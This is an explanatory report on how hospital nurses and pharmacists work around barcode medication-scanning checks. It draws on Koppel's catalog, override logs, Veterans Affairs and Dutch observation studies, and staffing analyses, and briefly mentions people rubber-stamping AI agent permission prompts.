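# How frontline workers bypass safety technology, from hospital barcode scanning to AI permission prompts

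## What a workaround is and how barcode checking works

In many hospitals, a nurse who is about to give a drug scans two barcodes, one on the patient's wristband and one on the drug's package, and software compares both with the doctor's order. The wristband scan guards against giving the drug to the wrong person, but some nurses scan a copy of the wristband barcode instead. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports such copies on medication carts, doorjambs, clipboards and nurses' own belt loops. A copy carries the same code as the wristband, so the software shows a match and records a completed check, even though the scan has not confirmed that the patient in the bed is the one the drug was ordered for.

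Researchers call such a practice a workaround. Workarounds also occur outside hospitals. Some factory workers disable machine guards, some drivers defeat the systems that monitor their attention, and some people who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer) approve the agent's requests without reading them. Barcode scanning is the easiest example to understand, because the check has few parts and most of the vocabulary also applies to the others.

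### Defining a workaround

Kobayashi, Fussell and colleagues (2005), who observed and interviewed staff at a large teaching medical center, defined workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow." *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) used the same definition. The definition fits a nurse who finds a torn wristband and types in the patient's number by hand. It fits the copied barcode on the cart less well, because staff may use the copy when nothing exceptional has happened, and it may stay there indefinitely.

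*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013), a review of 58 studies, defines a workaround more broadly, as behavior that may differ from what the organization prescribes or intends, and that circumvents or temporarily fixes an "evident or perceived" hindrance in order to reach a goal or reach it more readily. The obstacle therefore need not be real, and saving time is enough of a motive. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition without the word "temporarily." That change seems right, because Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, found eleven workarounds still in use in one Dutch hospital department more than two years after its new record system arrived.

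Boonstra and colleagues also list actions that do not count as workarounds, such as a nurse writing on paper while the computers are down or someone departing from the system once by accident.

All of these definitions measure behavior against a procedure, so any count of workarounds depends on the procedure as well as on what nurses do. After each medication round, Van der Veen's observers compared their notes with the hospital's or ward's own procedures. Koppel and colleagues point out that some former workarounds may since have become official "best practices," in which case their study would have missed them. Only 17 of the 58 studies in the 2013 review defined "workaround," which is a reason to be cautious when comparing figures across studies.

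### The barcode check, step by step

Hospitals check medications at the bedside because mistakes made there are rarely caught before they reach the patient. *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), a Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory review of error reports from the state's health facilities, cites an older study in which staff intercepted close to half of prescribing errors but only 2 percent of errors made while giving the drug.

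Koppel and colleagues break barcode medication administration into seven steps:

1. The nurse scans a personal ID badge to get into the system.
2. The nurse collects the drugs from a supply area.
3. The nurse reads the drug labels and checks them against the electronic medication record, the on-screen list of the patient's ordered and administered drugs.
4. The nurse scans the barcode on each drug package.
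5. The nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. The nurse gives the drug.
7. The nurse charts it, which means entering in the record that the patient received it.

The order of the steps matters because scanning an item after using it still fills in the record, but any alert comes too late to prevent the error. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, a study of a British scanning program, describes clinicians who scanned items late in this way. Step 3 also matters, although it involves no scanning. Northern Light Health's *BCMA Workflow*, an instruction sheet for staff, states that scanning adds a layer of safety and does not replace the ordinary process of giving drugs safely.

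The scans are supposed to confirm what nurses call the "five rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The route is how the drug enters the body, such as by mouth or into a vein. The wristband identifies the patient, the package identifies the product and its strength, and the software compares these with the order and its schedule. Some hospitals use longer lists; Northern Light Health adds right documentation and right reason.

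The software can only compare codes, so it can miss a wrong dose or a mislabeled package. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a nurse scanned a 1 mg tablet of bumetanide for a patient whose order was for 0.5 mg, then forgot to break the tablet in half. In another, the pharmacy had labeled a bottle of magnesium citrate as hydrogen peroxide, which was meant for a patient's face. Scanning would not have caught this error because staff scan the label. The check also requires a readable barcode on every package and every order to be in the electronic record, according to a brief from Macquarie University.

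If the codes do not match, the system sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can find the right drug or patient, or override the alert and give a reason. Many overrides are sensible. Koppel and colleagues quote one in which the pharmacy had sent a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order, so the nurse gave half and wrote that down. Nurses can also override when a barcode is missing or will not scan. The system logs every alert, override and administration in a central database.

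However, an alert is easy to miss. *Scanner Beep Only Means the Barcode Has Been Scanned* (2011), a warning from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, explains that scanners make the same beep whether the drug is right or wrong, and the result of the check appears on a screen. One Pennsylvania nurse walked into the wrong room, scanned the patient there and gave three incorrect drugs without looking at the screen, which showed that this was the wrong patient.

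### Soft stops and hard stops

A nurse who does see the alert can still give the drug. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory stresses that barcode alerts are not hard stops that physically prevent this, and that dismissing one may take only a press of the Enter key.

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes soft stops from hard stops. A soft stop gives information and usually requires only an acknowledgment. A hard stop prevents the user from taking a potentially dangerous action, or allows it only after a substantial further step, such as a call to a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" more broadly, for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include a box that accepts any answer. The stricter definition is more useful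 for thinking about bypasses, because an alert that accepts any answer does not prevent the user from going ahead.

One reason not to make every barcode alert a hard stop is that, in an emergency, a patient may need a drug before anyone has entered the order. A hard stop would then block a nurse who is right to give the drug, not only one who is mistaken. Hard stops also wouldn't prevent nurses from scanning a copied barcode on the cart, because the copy produces a match and so triggers no alert.

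### Overrides, slips and sabotage

The system offers the override and records its use, so a manager who reads the log can see that the nurse bypassed the check and often the stated reason. Scanning a copied barcode looks like a normal scan in the log.

Overrides can still be harmful. In another Pennsylvania report, a doctor had ordered chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic, but the pharmacy sent chlordiazepoxide, a sedative. The scanner showed a wrong-drug warning, but the nurse looked at the package, thought the name was correct, and overrode it. An override can also be a workaround. Some hospitals require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and Koppel and colleagues found that staff could avoid this check by using the official override function.

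Slips differ from workarounds because the person does not intend them. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, divides human failures into errors, which are unintended, and violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. Slips are errors that people make during familiar tasks. One nurse in Pennsylvania followed the scanning procedure exactly when she scanned an antibiotic and the patient's wristband, but she then put the drug down to answer a call bell, came back within about five minutes and hung it for a patient in a different room.

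Real incidents can mix these categories. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who misread an order for digoxin, a heart drug, as 60 mL, when the usual dose is 2.5 to 5 mL. She then picked up doxepin, an antidepressant, by accident. The screen warned that the drug was not on the patient's profile. She typed in doxepin's product code by hand, replacing the one the pharmacy had entered, and the patient received 60 mL of the wrong drug. Misreading the dose and taking the wrong bottle were errors, but she typed in the code deliberately, presumably believing she was correcting a fault in the system.

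Sabotage is also deliberate, but it is meant to cause damage. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore energy safety regulator, says in its guidance *Human factors* that violations tend to be well-intentioned and aimed at finishing or simplifying a task. Koppel and colleagues judged that none of the fifteen types of workaround they identified was malicious, and Debono and colleagues excluded malicious violations from their 2013 review.

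### Work as imagined and work as done

One common explanation for why well-meaning people bypass a check is that the procedure describes a slightly different job from the one they have. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, call the job in the procedure "work-as-imagined" and the job people carry out "work-as-done." An article from the Flight Safety Foundation associates work-as-imagined with designers and managers, at the "blunt end" of an organization, and work-as-done with pilots, mechanics and others at the "sharp end."

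The barcode scanning procedure assumes a computer at the bedside, but Koppel and colleagues found that some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms, so nurses left the cart in the hallway and took only the scanner in. A nurse who does this can scan the patient and still not see the alarm on the cart.

Hollnagel and colleagues trace the faith in work-as-imagined partly to Scientific Management, an early twentieth-century program that timed and analyzed tasks to find the single best method for workers to follow. They doubt that anyone could specify clinical work so completely. Some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and Hollnagel and colleagues argue that requiring staff to use all of them continuously would shut the system down.

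The gap between the imagined version of the work and what staff actually do may mean that the procedure needs changing. An article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary warns that treating the gap as a measure of how far staff have strayed assumes the imagined version is correct.

### Two views of deviation

Safety researchers disagree about what a departure from procedure means, and some see every departure as a hazard. *Nurses' perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice* (Bianchi and Ghirotto, 2021) builds this view into its definition of a workaround as non-compliance and a violation of rules "that may prevent adverse events." Hollnagel and colleagues call the general outlook Safety-I. People who hold it define safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, look for the causes of failures to remove them, and treat workers as a liability because they are the most variable part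 of the system.

Barcode scanning offers a good argument for this view. The wristband scan is meant to catch the cases where a nurse is sure of the patient's identity but wrong. The nurse can't tell these cases from the others, so one who scans only when in doubt will skip the scan when it would have helped. Another worry is that skipping scans becomes a habit. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, cites the suggestion that violations that become routine can let work drift toward or past the limits of safety.

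In the other view, called Safety-II, some departures from procedure keep patients safe. Hollnagel and colleagues point out that care usually goes well. If something fails once in 10,000 times, it succeeds the other 9,999, and investigators who study only failures learn nothing about why. They argue that care goes well because clinicians constantly adjust to conditions that procedures don't cover. These adjustments occasionally end badly, but a hospital that eliminated them would lose the good outcomes too. A nurse who gives an urgently needed drug without scanning is making this kind of adjustment. A nurse who starts an intravenous drug without waking the patient to scan a wristband may be making one too.

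Leveson (2020) disputes the contrast in *Safety III*, arguing that Safety-I is little or nothing like what safety engineers do now or have done for at least 70 years. Her objection is to the history, and hospitals may still behave as the label describes. Debono and colleagues (2025) think that they mostly do, and suggest that regulatory pressure or norms of risk management may be the reason. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves want to combine the two approaches, and accept that many adverse events can still be handled in the Safety-I way.

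Safety-II has its own difficulty when a check guards against something rare. A nurse who scans the copy on the cart will almost always be next to the right patient, so a long run of uneventful doses is likely whether the practice is harmless or will eventually kill someone. Past success is therefore weak evidence that the practice is safe.

The benefits and risks of a workaround may also fall on different people. Boonstra and colleagues describe doctors and nurses who close pop-up reminders without reading them, including one that asks them to verify a patient's allergies. Closing it saves time and keeps the conversation going, but the patient may never be asked about allergies.

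## Barcode workarounds and their causes in five US hospitals

Koppel and colleagues included the copied barcodes on carts and belt loops in a catalog of workarounds they compiled between 2003 and 2006. The catalog covers a 470-bed academic hospital in the Midwest and four East Coast hospitals in a single 929-bed health system. Team members had been studying barcode scanning separately, and they pooled their work when they realized they were all seeing the same shortcuts.

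Nurses may be reluctant to discuss shortcuts that could lead to errors, so the team combined five methods. They observed and shadowed nurses giving drugs at two of the hospitals. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, IT staff and nursing leaders, and took part in staff meetings about the scanners. The Midwestern hospital also ran a failure mode and effects analysis, in which a group of staff goes through a process and lists the ways it could go wrong. The group found 202, and 92 of them involved the barcode system. Finally, the team analyzed one month of the override log from the East Coast hospitals, including the reasons nurses entered.

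Observers can spot a copied barcode, which doesn't show up in the log, but the log covers far more doses than anyone could watch. The nurses knew they were being watched, and Koppel and colleagues expect that this made them follow the rules more closely than usual, so the catalog is more likely to miss workarounds than to exaggerate them.

### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

The catalog divides the workarounds into three groups. In seven workarounds, staff skip a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning it or scanning it without first reading the label. In one, they work out of sequence by charting a drug before the patient has taken it. In the other seven, they take an unauthorized step, such as scanning a copied wristband, carrying several patients' drugs at once, or muting the scanner's alarm to avoid disturbing patients.

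The list uses the word "workaround" loosely in places. It includes doctors who do not check the electronic medication record, sometimes because they have no login. Doctors without a login face an obstacle but have not worked around it.

Koppel and colleagues also list 31 probable causes of the workarounds. Eleven concern the technology, including dying batteries, dropped network connections and tasks that take several screens to finish. Twelve concern the organization, including how a hospital buys, labels and dispenses drugs, trains its staff and writes its policies. One of these twelve is inadequate staffing, which the team did not measure. Three causes concern the task itself, and two concern patients, who may be asleep or too agitated to scan. The last three concern the surroundings, such as a noisy hallway or a refrigerator far from the scanner.

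Few workarounds have a single cause. The researchers link giving a drug without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes, so a hospital that replaced every damaged label would still have nurses who skipped scans because of a dead battery or an emergency. The researchers also link slow or awkward scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds. They inferred these links from their observations, staff accounts and the failure analysis, and did not test whether removing a cause reduced workarounds.

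### From cause to possible error

Some drug packages had a label that reminded staff to scan the barcode but covered it. When the scanner can't read a package and the patient needs the drug, the nurse can override the scan and give it, but then only a careful reading of the package will catch a wrong drug or strength. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who skipped the scan and started an infusion of esmolol, which slows the heart, instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. It does not give the nurse's reason for skipping the scan.

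Some carts were too big for patients' rooms, and battery problems also kept carts in the hallway. After some batteries failed, staff began charging them continually, which made them fail sooner. A cart plugged into a hallway outlet couldn't go to the bedside even if it fit through the door. Nurses who scanned drugs in the hallway missed alarms. They also charted the drugs too early, because the software prompted them to record each drug right after the scan. If the patient then refused the drug or vomited, the record showed a dose that the patient hadn't taken.

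Some nurses took a different shortcut when a dose came in several packages. They should have scanned every package, but they scanned one package several times, which gave the software the right total. The scanner then could not detect whether one of four supposed 50 mg tablets was a different strength, or a different drug that looked similar. One of the Pennsylvania reports describes an error of this kind. A nurse took the wrong amount of methadone, an opioid, from a dispensing cabinet, scanned one tablet and typed in the prescribed dose by hand. Scanning each tablet would probably have exposed the mistake.

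Purchasing decisions can also lead to false records. Koppel and colleagues mention a hospital that bought 10 mg morphine syringes although the typical dose was 2 mg. A nurse with an order for 4 mg could scan the syringe and give the right amount, but the software recorded 10 mg unless the nurse took several extra steps to correct it. Some nurses left the error in place, which could badly mislead a doctor who later consulted the record to decide on the next dose.

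Some nurses took all of a patient's drugs out of their packages and stuck the barcodes on a sleeve or the cart so they could scan them in one motion. When a patient couldn't swallow everything, the leftover tablets stayed on the cart without labels, and more accumulated as the cart went from room to room.

Apart from the Pennsylvania cases, these are possible errors that Koppel and colleagues derived from the five rights and the failure analysis. They did not track mistakes or harm to patients, and they declined to say which workarounds are the most dangerous.

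### What the override log recorded

In December 2005, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals gave 307,698 doses of medication. For 31,772 of these, or 10.3 percent, they overrode the drug scan and gave a reason that the researchers could classify. That is about a thousand overrides a day, or roughly one per bed.

Nurses also overrode the wristband scan 6,035 times, on 4.2 percent of the occasions when they gave a patient one or more drugs. Koppel and colleagues' subtotals for patient scans are inconsistent, with 3,785 overrides before exclusions and 6,035 after them. The table below therefore uses only the final figures to show the main reasons nurses gave.

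| Reason for the override | Drug scans | Patient scans |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, no cause specified | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode or wristband missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Unusual process, such as a drug brought from home | 1,385 | 8 |
| Pharmacy supplied a different dose or form | 1,098 | none listed |
| Equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
| Procedure did not fit, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
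| Scanning slower or harder than the alternative | 35 | 12 |
| Location without working scanners | 13 | 373 |
| Order not yet in the system | 8 | 7 |
| **All classified overrides** | **31,772** | **6,035** |

Some overrides count toward more than one cause, so the rows add up to more than the totals. Even so, most overrides clearly followed a failed scan. Relatively few nurses had seen a warning about the wrong drug and decided to ignore it. The 10.3 percent figure is therefore a better measure of how often scanning fails than of how often nurses ignore warnings.

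The largest category, with 24,620 reports that a drug would not scan, is also the least informative. The fault could lie in the barcode, the scanner or the software, so a manager can't tell from these reports whether to buy new scanners or new labels. A nurse who never tried to scan could presumably choose the same reason.

Nurses blamed equipment for more than twice as many failed patient scans as failed drug scans, which is another sign that the reasons they gave are unreliable. A broken scanner should stop a nurse from scanning both wristbands and drugs, and because one patient often gets several drugs, it should block more drug scans than patient scans. Nurses probably recorded some equipment failures as drugs that "would not scan."

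In the override log, nurses almost never wrote that scanning took too long, but Koppel and colleagues concluded from their wider evidence that most workarounds are attempts to save time. Both can be true, because a nurse who saves time by scanning a copied wristband has no override to explain, and one who does override has little reason to admit being in a hurry. The log is therefore weak evidence about time pressure, though it is good evidence about broken labels and wristbands.

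The same hospitals also had evidence that scanning helps. After 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient between June 2006 and May 2007, staff apparently changed what they were doing, for example by getting a different drug. That is nearly four such alerts for every 1,000 times a nurse gave a drug or identified a patient. Nobody knows how many of these mismatches would have harmed someone.

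If mismatches occurred at about this rate among the 31,772 doses with an overridden drug scan, a working scan would have stopped around 120 of those doses in a single month. This is a rough calculation, and nurses might have caught some of the mistakes by reading the label. But the wrong drug is as likely to have a torn barcode as the right one, so there is no obvious reason to expect the unscanned doses to be much safer.

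### Earlier observations in Veterans Affairs hospitals

Nurses were already working around barcode scanners when the technology was new. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs the US government's hospitals for veterans, required all of them to adopt barcode scanning by 2000. For *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding* (Patterson, Cook and Render, 2002), one observer watched 7 nurses at one of these hospitals before scanning was introduced and 26 nurses at three of them afterward.

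The software in these hospitals was stricter than the software in the East Coast hospitals because nurses could not override a mismatch alert. They could, however, type in a patient's or drug's number instead of scanning it. Every nurse typed in at least one patient number, which, like scanning a copied wristband, does not confirm who is in the bed. Some nurses avoided scanning the patient's wrist in other ways, such as by scanning an ID card or a spare wristband stapled into the paper record next to a photograph.

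The nurses agreed that typing was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room, but they also gave reasons related to patient care. Most tried not to wake patients or interrupt their conversations with family. Several gave up the safety check of scanning partly so that they could prepare drugs without distraction and spot mistakes in the orders. They had found that patients tend to ask for something once a nurse comes over to scan them.

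In another case, a patient arrived with continuing chest pain, and a doctor ordered two urgent drugs by computer without telling the nurse. The barcode software displayed only orders that a pharmacist had verified, so these did not appear. The nurse had expected the orders, found them in a separate system, and took one of the drugs from another patient's drawer. He could not chart it until the order appeared in the barcode software, and when he scanned it several hours later, the software recorded the later time. Patterson and colleagues point out that a nurse on the next shift could rely on that time and delay the next dose.

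The scanners also made it easier to monitor nurses' punctuality. The software required an explanation for late doses, and several nurses worried that managers would compare them with one another. One thought her colleagues would put off urgent tasks to give drugs on time.

*Compliance with intended use of Bar Code Medication Administration* (Patterson, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) compared small samples of nurses on wards for short-term and long-term patients. In acute care, 8 of 15 nurses (53 percent) scanned wristbands to identify patients, compared with 1 of 13 (8 percent) in long-term care. Only 23 percent of the long-term care nurses gave a drug immediately after scanning it, compared with 93 percent in acute care. One likely reason long-term care nurses scanned fewer wristbands is that their patients were especially prone to take them off because of swelling or discomfort, as the 2002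 study found.

In the 2002 study, nurses skipped wristband scans more often than drug scans. A larger survey, which the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites, found the same pattern at 85 hospitals in a private chain in 2004. Staff there scanned 86 percent of drug labels but only 64 percent of wristbands. The East Coast log shows the reverse, with more overrides for drugs than for patients. Differences in software and counting may explain some of this, and so may copied barcodes, because a nurse who scans a copy doesn't need to override the patient scan. If so, the patient figure of 4.2 percent is low partly because of a workaround that doesn't appear in the log.

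### Which causes persist

Most American hospitals adopted scanning after these problems were known. The share that scan drugs at the bedside rose from 1.5 percent in 2002 to 92.6 percent in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*. Many of the same complaints appear in recent research, even though later buyers could have learned from the early ones.

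*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All 11 identified barriers to scanning, and eight described workarounds. The barriers include torn and missing wristbands, damaged barcodes, dead batteries, too few scanners, and carts that can't enter the rooms of patients in isolation. The wording of several barriers closely matches the 2008 catalog, which is probably one of the 11 studies, so the review doesn't confirm the catalog fully independently. It also doesn't show how common each barrier is today.

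*Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (Laakkonen, Kvarnström and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of persistence. In January 2023, the researchers held focus groups with 14 pharmacists at a children's hospital in Helsinki, which had introduced barcode scanning in 2020 as part of a new record system. The pharmacists prepared drugs on the wards, so they could describe problems that arise before a nurse reaches the bedside.

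Many of their problems came from packaging. Some ampoules, which are small glass containers of injectable drugs, had no barcode because the manufacturer had put it only on the cardboard box. Staff hesitated to take a whole box out of the refrigerator just to scan it. Some cut the barcodes from boxes, kept them in the medicine room, and scanned them when they prepared a dose. This has the same weakness as a copied wristband, because the cut-out barcode will match the order even if the person has picked up the wrong ampoule. Other packages carried several codes, only some of which worked, and staff who didn't know which to use had no time to try them all.

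The pharmacists also reported scanning one ampoule when they had used several, much as nurses in the American hospitals had scanned one package repeatedly. Some scanned all the ingredients in one room, then mixed the drug from memory in another. Staff still sometimes skipped the bedside scan when a child was asleep, in case the scanner's sound or light woke them.

The pharmacists said that scanning made their work safer and that the benefits were worth the extra time. One thought it unsafe to continue with a drug that would not scan. Believing in the check evidently doesn't prevent workarounds when the barcode is missing. But the pharmacists also described colleagues with negative attitudes and cases where staff could have scanned but did not, so faulty packaging can't be the whole explanation. The focus groups don't show how much each factor contributes.

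Barcodes on medicine packs seem to be getting less common in Britain. Packs used to require a two-dimensional barcode, a square pattern that can hold a batch number and expiry date as well as the product's identity. This became optional in January 2025 under the Windsor Framework, a trade agreement between Britain and the European Union. According to PRSB's *Feb 2026 A4BC Forum Meeting Summary* (2026), manufacturers have been removing the codes, especially from generic drugs, which have low profit margins, to reduce printing and production costs.

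GS1 UK's *The impact of missing and inaccurate barcodes on NHS pharmacy services*, published in August 2026, reports a survey of 44 hospital trusts and similar organizations. Of these, 57 percent said faulty barcodes caused moderate to severe disruption to their pharmacy work. In the previous month, 64 percent had received medicines with no barcode, 46 percent medicines with a barcode that wouldn't scan, and 25 percent medicines with an incorrect barcode.

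GS1 UK promotes the barcode standards that it wants the government to consider making mandatory, so it has an interest in the result. The survey was also voluntary, and pharmacies with barcode trouble may have been more likely to respond. Krol (2026), in *Barcode issues disrupting pharmacy work at more than half of NHS trusts*, applies the 57 percent to trusts in general, which a voluntary sample can't support. Organizations that had received packs without barcodes often reported small numbers of them, most commonly between 1 and 50. The survey asked about pharmacies, so it is only indirectly relevant to bedside scanning.

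Some support comes from people with no stake in selling barcodes. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *RPS calls for mandatory 2D barcodes on medicines packs* (2026) notes that several official defect notices in 2025 involved barcode or labeling problems, including one for the cholesterol drug simvastatin. England's patient safety commissioner also warned that year that barcode errors pose critical risks to patients. In August 2026, the health department told the journal that it was examining which barcodes to require.

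### Remedies, and how little anyone has measured

Koppel and colleagues argue that following the procedure should almost always be easier than working around it. They recommend that before installing a system, hospitals look for problems such as carts that don't fit or rooms the wireless network doesn't reach, and work out what staff should do when a scan is impossible. They also recommend contracts that require vendors to fix faults that force nurses to override alerts. After installation, hospitals should keep monitoring how people use the scanners, because each change in software or routine may bring new workarounds. Koppel and colleagues prefer coaching to punishment and doubt that more rules would help.

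In the 2002 study, Patterson's group had already proposed changes to fit the software to the work. Nurses would scan the wristband after preparing the drugs, which would remove one reason to avoid the patient, and would no longer have to explain every late dose in writing. In *Fifteen best practice recommendations for bar-code medication administration*, Patterson, Rogers and Render advise replacing wristbands weekly in long-term care so that they scan more reliably.

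Missing drug barcodes are harder for a hospital to fix. Its pharmacy can repackage drugs and print its own labels, but sometimes the wrong barcode goes on a drug. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites a set of reports from 2006 in which 65 of 128 labeling errors involved one product's barcode on a different product. This mistake is more dangerous than an unreadable barcode, which at least alerts the nurse to a problem, because the scanner can show a match for the wrong drug.

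Much of this relabeling would be unnecessary if manufacturers printed a code on every ampoule and tablet pocket. European associations of hospital pharmacists and drug companies issued joint guidance on such codes in September 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmacy and industry bodies publish guidance on barcodes for individual medicines doses*). If manufacturers followed this guidance, Helsinki would no longer need its barcode cuttings.

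There is little evidence that any of these repairs reduces workarounds. One of the health systems in the 2008 study replaced the batteries in all its machines, and Koppel and colleagues report that changes to equipment and policy reduced several workarounds, but they don't say by how much. They also don't report how many overrides disappeared after a hospital fixed its labels or wristbands, which a manager deciding where to spend money would most want to know. Eighteen years later, Laakkonen and colleagues were still calling for research on which interventions get staff to use the scanners as intended.

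Retraining is an alternative to repairs, but its effect may not last. *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals* describes a British site that repeated its training when clinicians returned to old habits. One person there said that after a few months "it goes back to how it was."

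## Workarounds, workload and medication errors in four Dutch hospitals

Koppel and colleagues described errors that workarounds could cause but did not count actual errors. Researchers in the Netherlands later watched nurses give nearly 6,000 doses and recorded the workarounds and errors. How much a workaround matters depends partly on how many errors scanning prevents when nurses use it properly.

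### What scanning prevents

The best-known estimate of how much scanning reduces errors comes from a 2010 study by Poon and colleagues of an academic medical center that had introduced scanning together with an electronic medication record. According to the *Factsheet* (2026) on barcode scanning from the Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that grades hospitals on safety, errors in giving drugs fell by 41.1 percent, not counting errors of timing. Potential adverse drug events, which are errors that could have injured the patient, fell by 50.8 percent.

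Other results are less consistent. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors of dose, drug, patient and route but has little effect on late or early doses. The individual studies disagree considerably. The thesis *Information technology and medication safety* (Van der Veen, 2018) cites a review in which errors fell significantly in three studies and rose significantly in one. Most of the research is from the US, where most hospital drugs come in single-dose packages. British wards mostly keep drugs in the manufacturer's original packs, so the results may not apply there.

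A newer review leaves the question open. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 studies of such interventions and found that they lowered the odds of an error by about 30 percent. The interventions included training courses and special tabards for nurses on drug rounds. Technology did best, but that group includes infusion pumps and a dose calculator. The results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

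Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021) report a more direct test in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration errors*. They observed six wards of a university hospital in Rotterdam before and after it introduced scanning. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5 to 15.8 percent. Potentially harmful errors fell by a much larger proportion, from 44 in 1,490 doses to 5 in 1,630.

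However, the hospital had also installed a machine in its pharmacy that packed most oral drugs in individually barcoded bags. After the change, nurses scanned the drug for only 55.9 percent of doses and the patient for only 13.6 percent, and some had stuck patients' barcodes to the beds. Because nurses so rarely scanned patients, much of the improvement may have come from the new packaging. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for the bedside check.

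### Watching 5,793 doses

The larger Dutch study, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), covered four of the eight hospitals in the country that already used scanning when the researchers planned it. Between 2014 and 2016, three pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses as they gave 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients on medical and surgical wards.

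The team used disguised observation, in which the nurses knew someone was watching them but not exactly what the observer was recording. According to the study protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), observers would say they were there to monitor the ward's medication distribution system. Observers had to pass an exam and practice for a week before their observations counted. After each round, the researchers compared the observers' notes with the doctors' orders to find errors.

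The researchers planned the study on the assumption that 8 percent of doses would involve a workaround, but the observed share was about eight times as high. The 2018 abstract gives 66 percent. In a 2020 analysis of the same observations, van der Veen and colleagues reported workarounds in 3,633 of 5,793 doses, or 62.7 percent. They credit this count to the 2018 paper and do not explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because the counts behind it are available.

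Of the 3,633 doses with a workaround, 1,307 (36 percent) involved a procedural workaround, such as not scanning anything. Another 1,017 (28 percent) involved a problem with scanning the patient, typically a missing wristband. In 400 cases (11 percent), the workaround involved the drug scan, with nurses scanning drugs ahead of time, scanning them for several patients at once, or ignoring an alert.

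The researchers counted departures from local procedures, which differed between hospitals, so the 62.7 percent does not measure how often nurses took risks. For a dose of several tablets, two hospitals told nurses to scan one tablet and type in the number. A third told them to scan every tablet, so scanning one and typing in the number was a workaround there. Some short-stay surgical patients did not wear wristbands because the official procedure was to attach them to the medication cart, whereas nurses in the American hospitals were breaking the rules when they scanned a barcode on a cart.

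### What an odds ratio of 3.06 means

Van der Veen and colleagues found that a dose with a workaround had 3.06 times the odds of an error, after adjusting for other differences between doses. Values from 2.49 to 3.78 were reasonably compatible with the data (the 95 percent confidence interval), which is strong evidence of an association.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of doses without a workaround had an error. The odds would be 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.06 gives odds of about 0.161 for doses with a workaround. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds, or 1.161, converts them back into a probability of about 0.14, so about 14 percent of doses with a workaround would have an error.

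The odds ratio here is close to the ratio of the two percentages because errors are fairly rare. The two ratios can be very different when an event is common, as workarounds were in these hospitals.

### Staffing, time of day and experience

The 2020 analysis was meant to identify conditions that made workarounds more likely. The percentages in the table come from the published counts. The odds ratios are adjusted for the other factors in the analysis. A confidence interval that includes 1 means the difference is not statistically significant.

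| Comparison | Doses with a workaround | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse, against five or fewer | 85% against 45% | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
| Round from 6 to 10 p.m., against 6 to 10 a.m. | 94% against 54% | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Round from 2 to 6 p.m., against 6 to 10 a.m. | 50% against 54% | 1.60 (1.05–2.45) |
| Drug not taken by mouth, against oral drug | 67% against 62% | 1.28 (1.05–1.57) |
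| At least two years' nursing experience, against less | 63% against 60% | 1.03 (0.60–1.76) |
| Under 99% of drugs barcoded, against 99% or more | 66% against 53% | 1.22 (0.47–3.15) |

Staffing had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 5.61. Workarounds were slightly less than twice as common on thinly staffed shifts as on better-staffed ones. The odds ratio does not mean they were more than five times as common, which would be impossible because nurses on the better-staffed shifts already used a workaround for 45 percent of doses.

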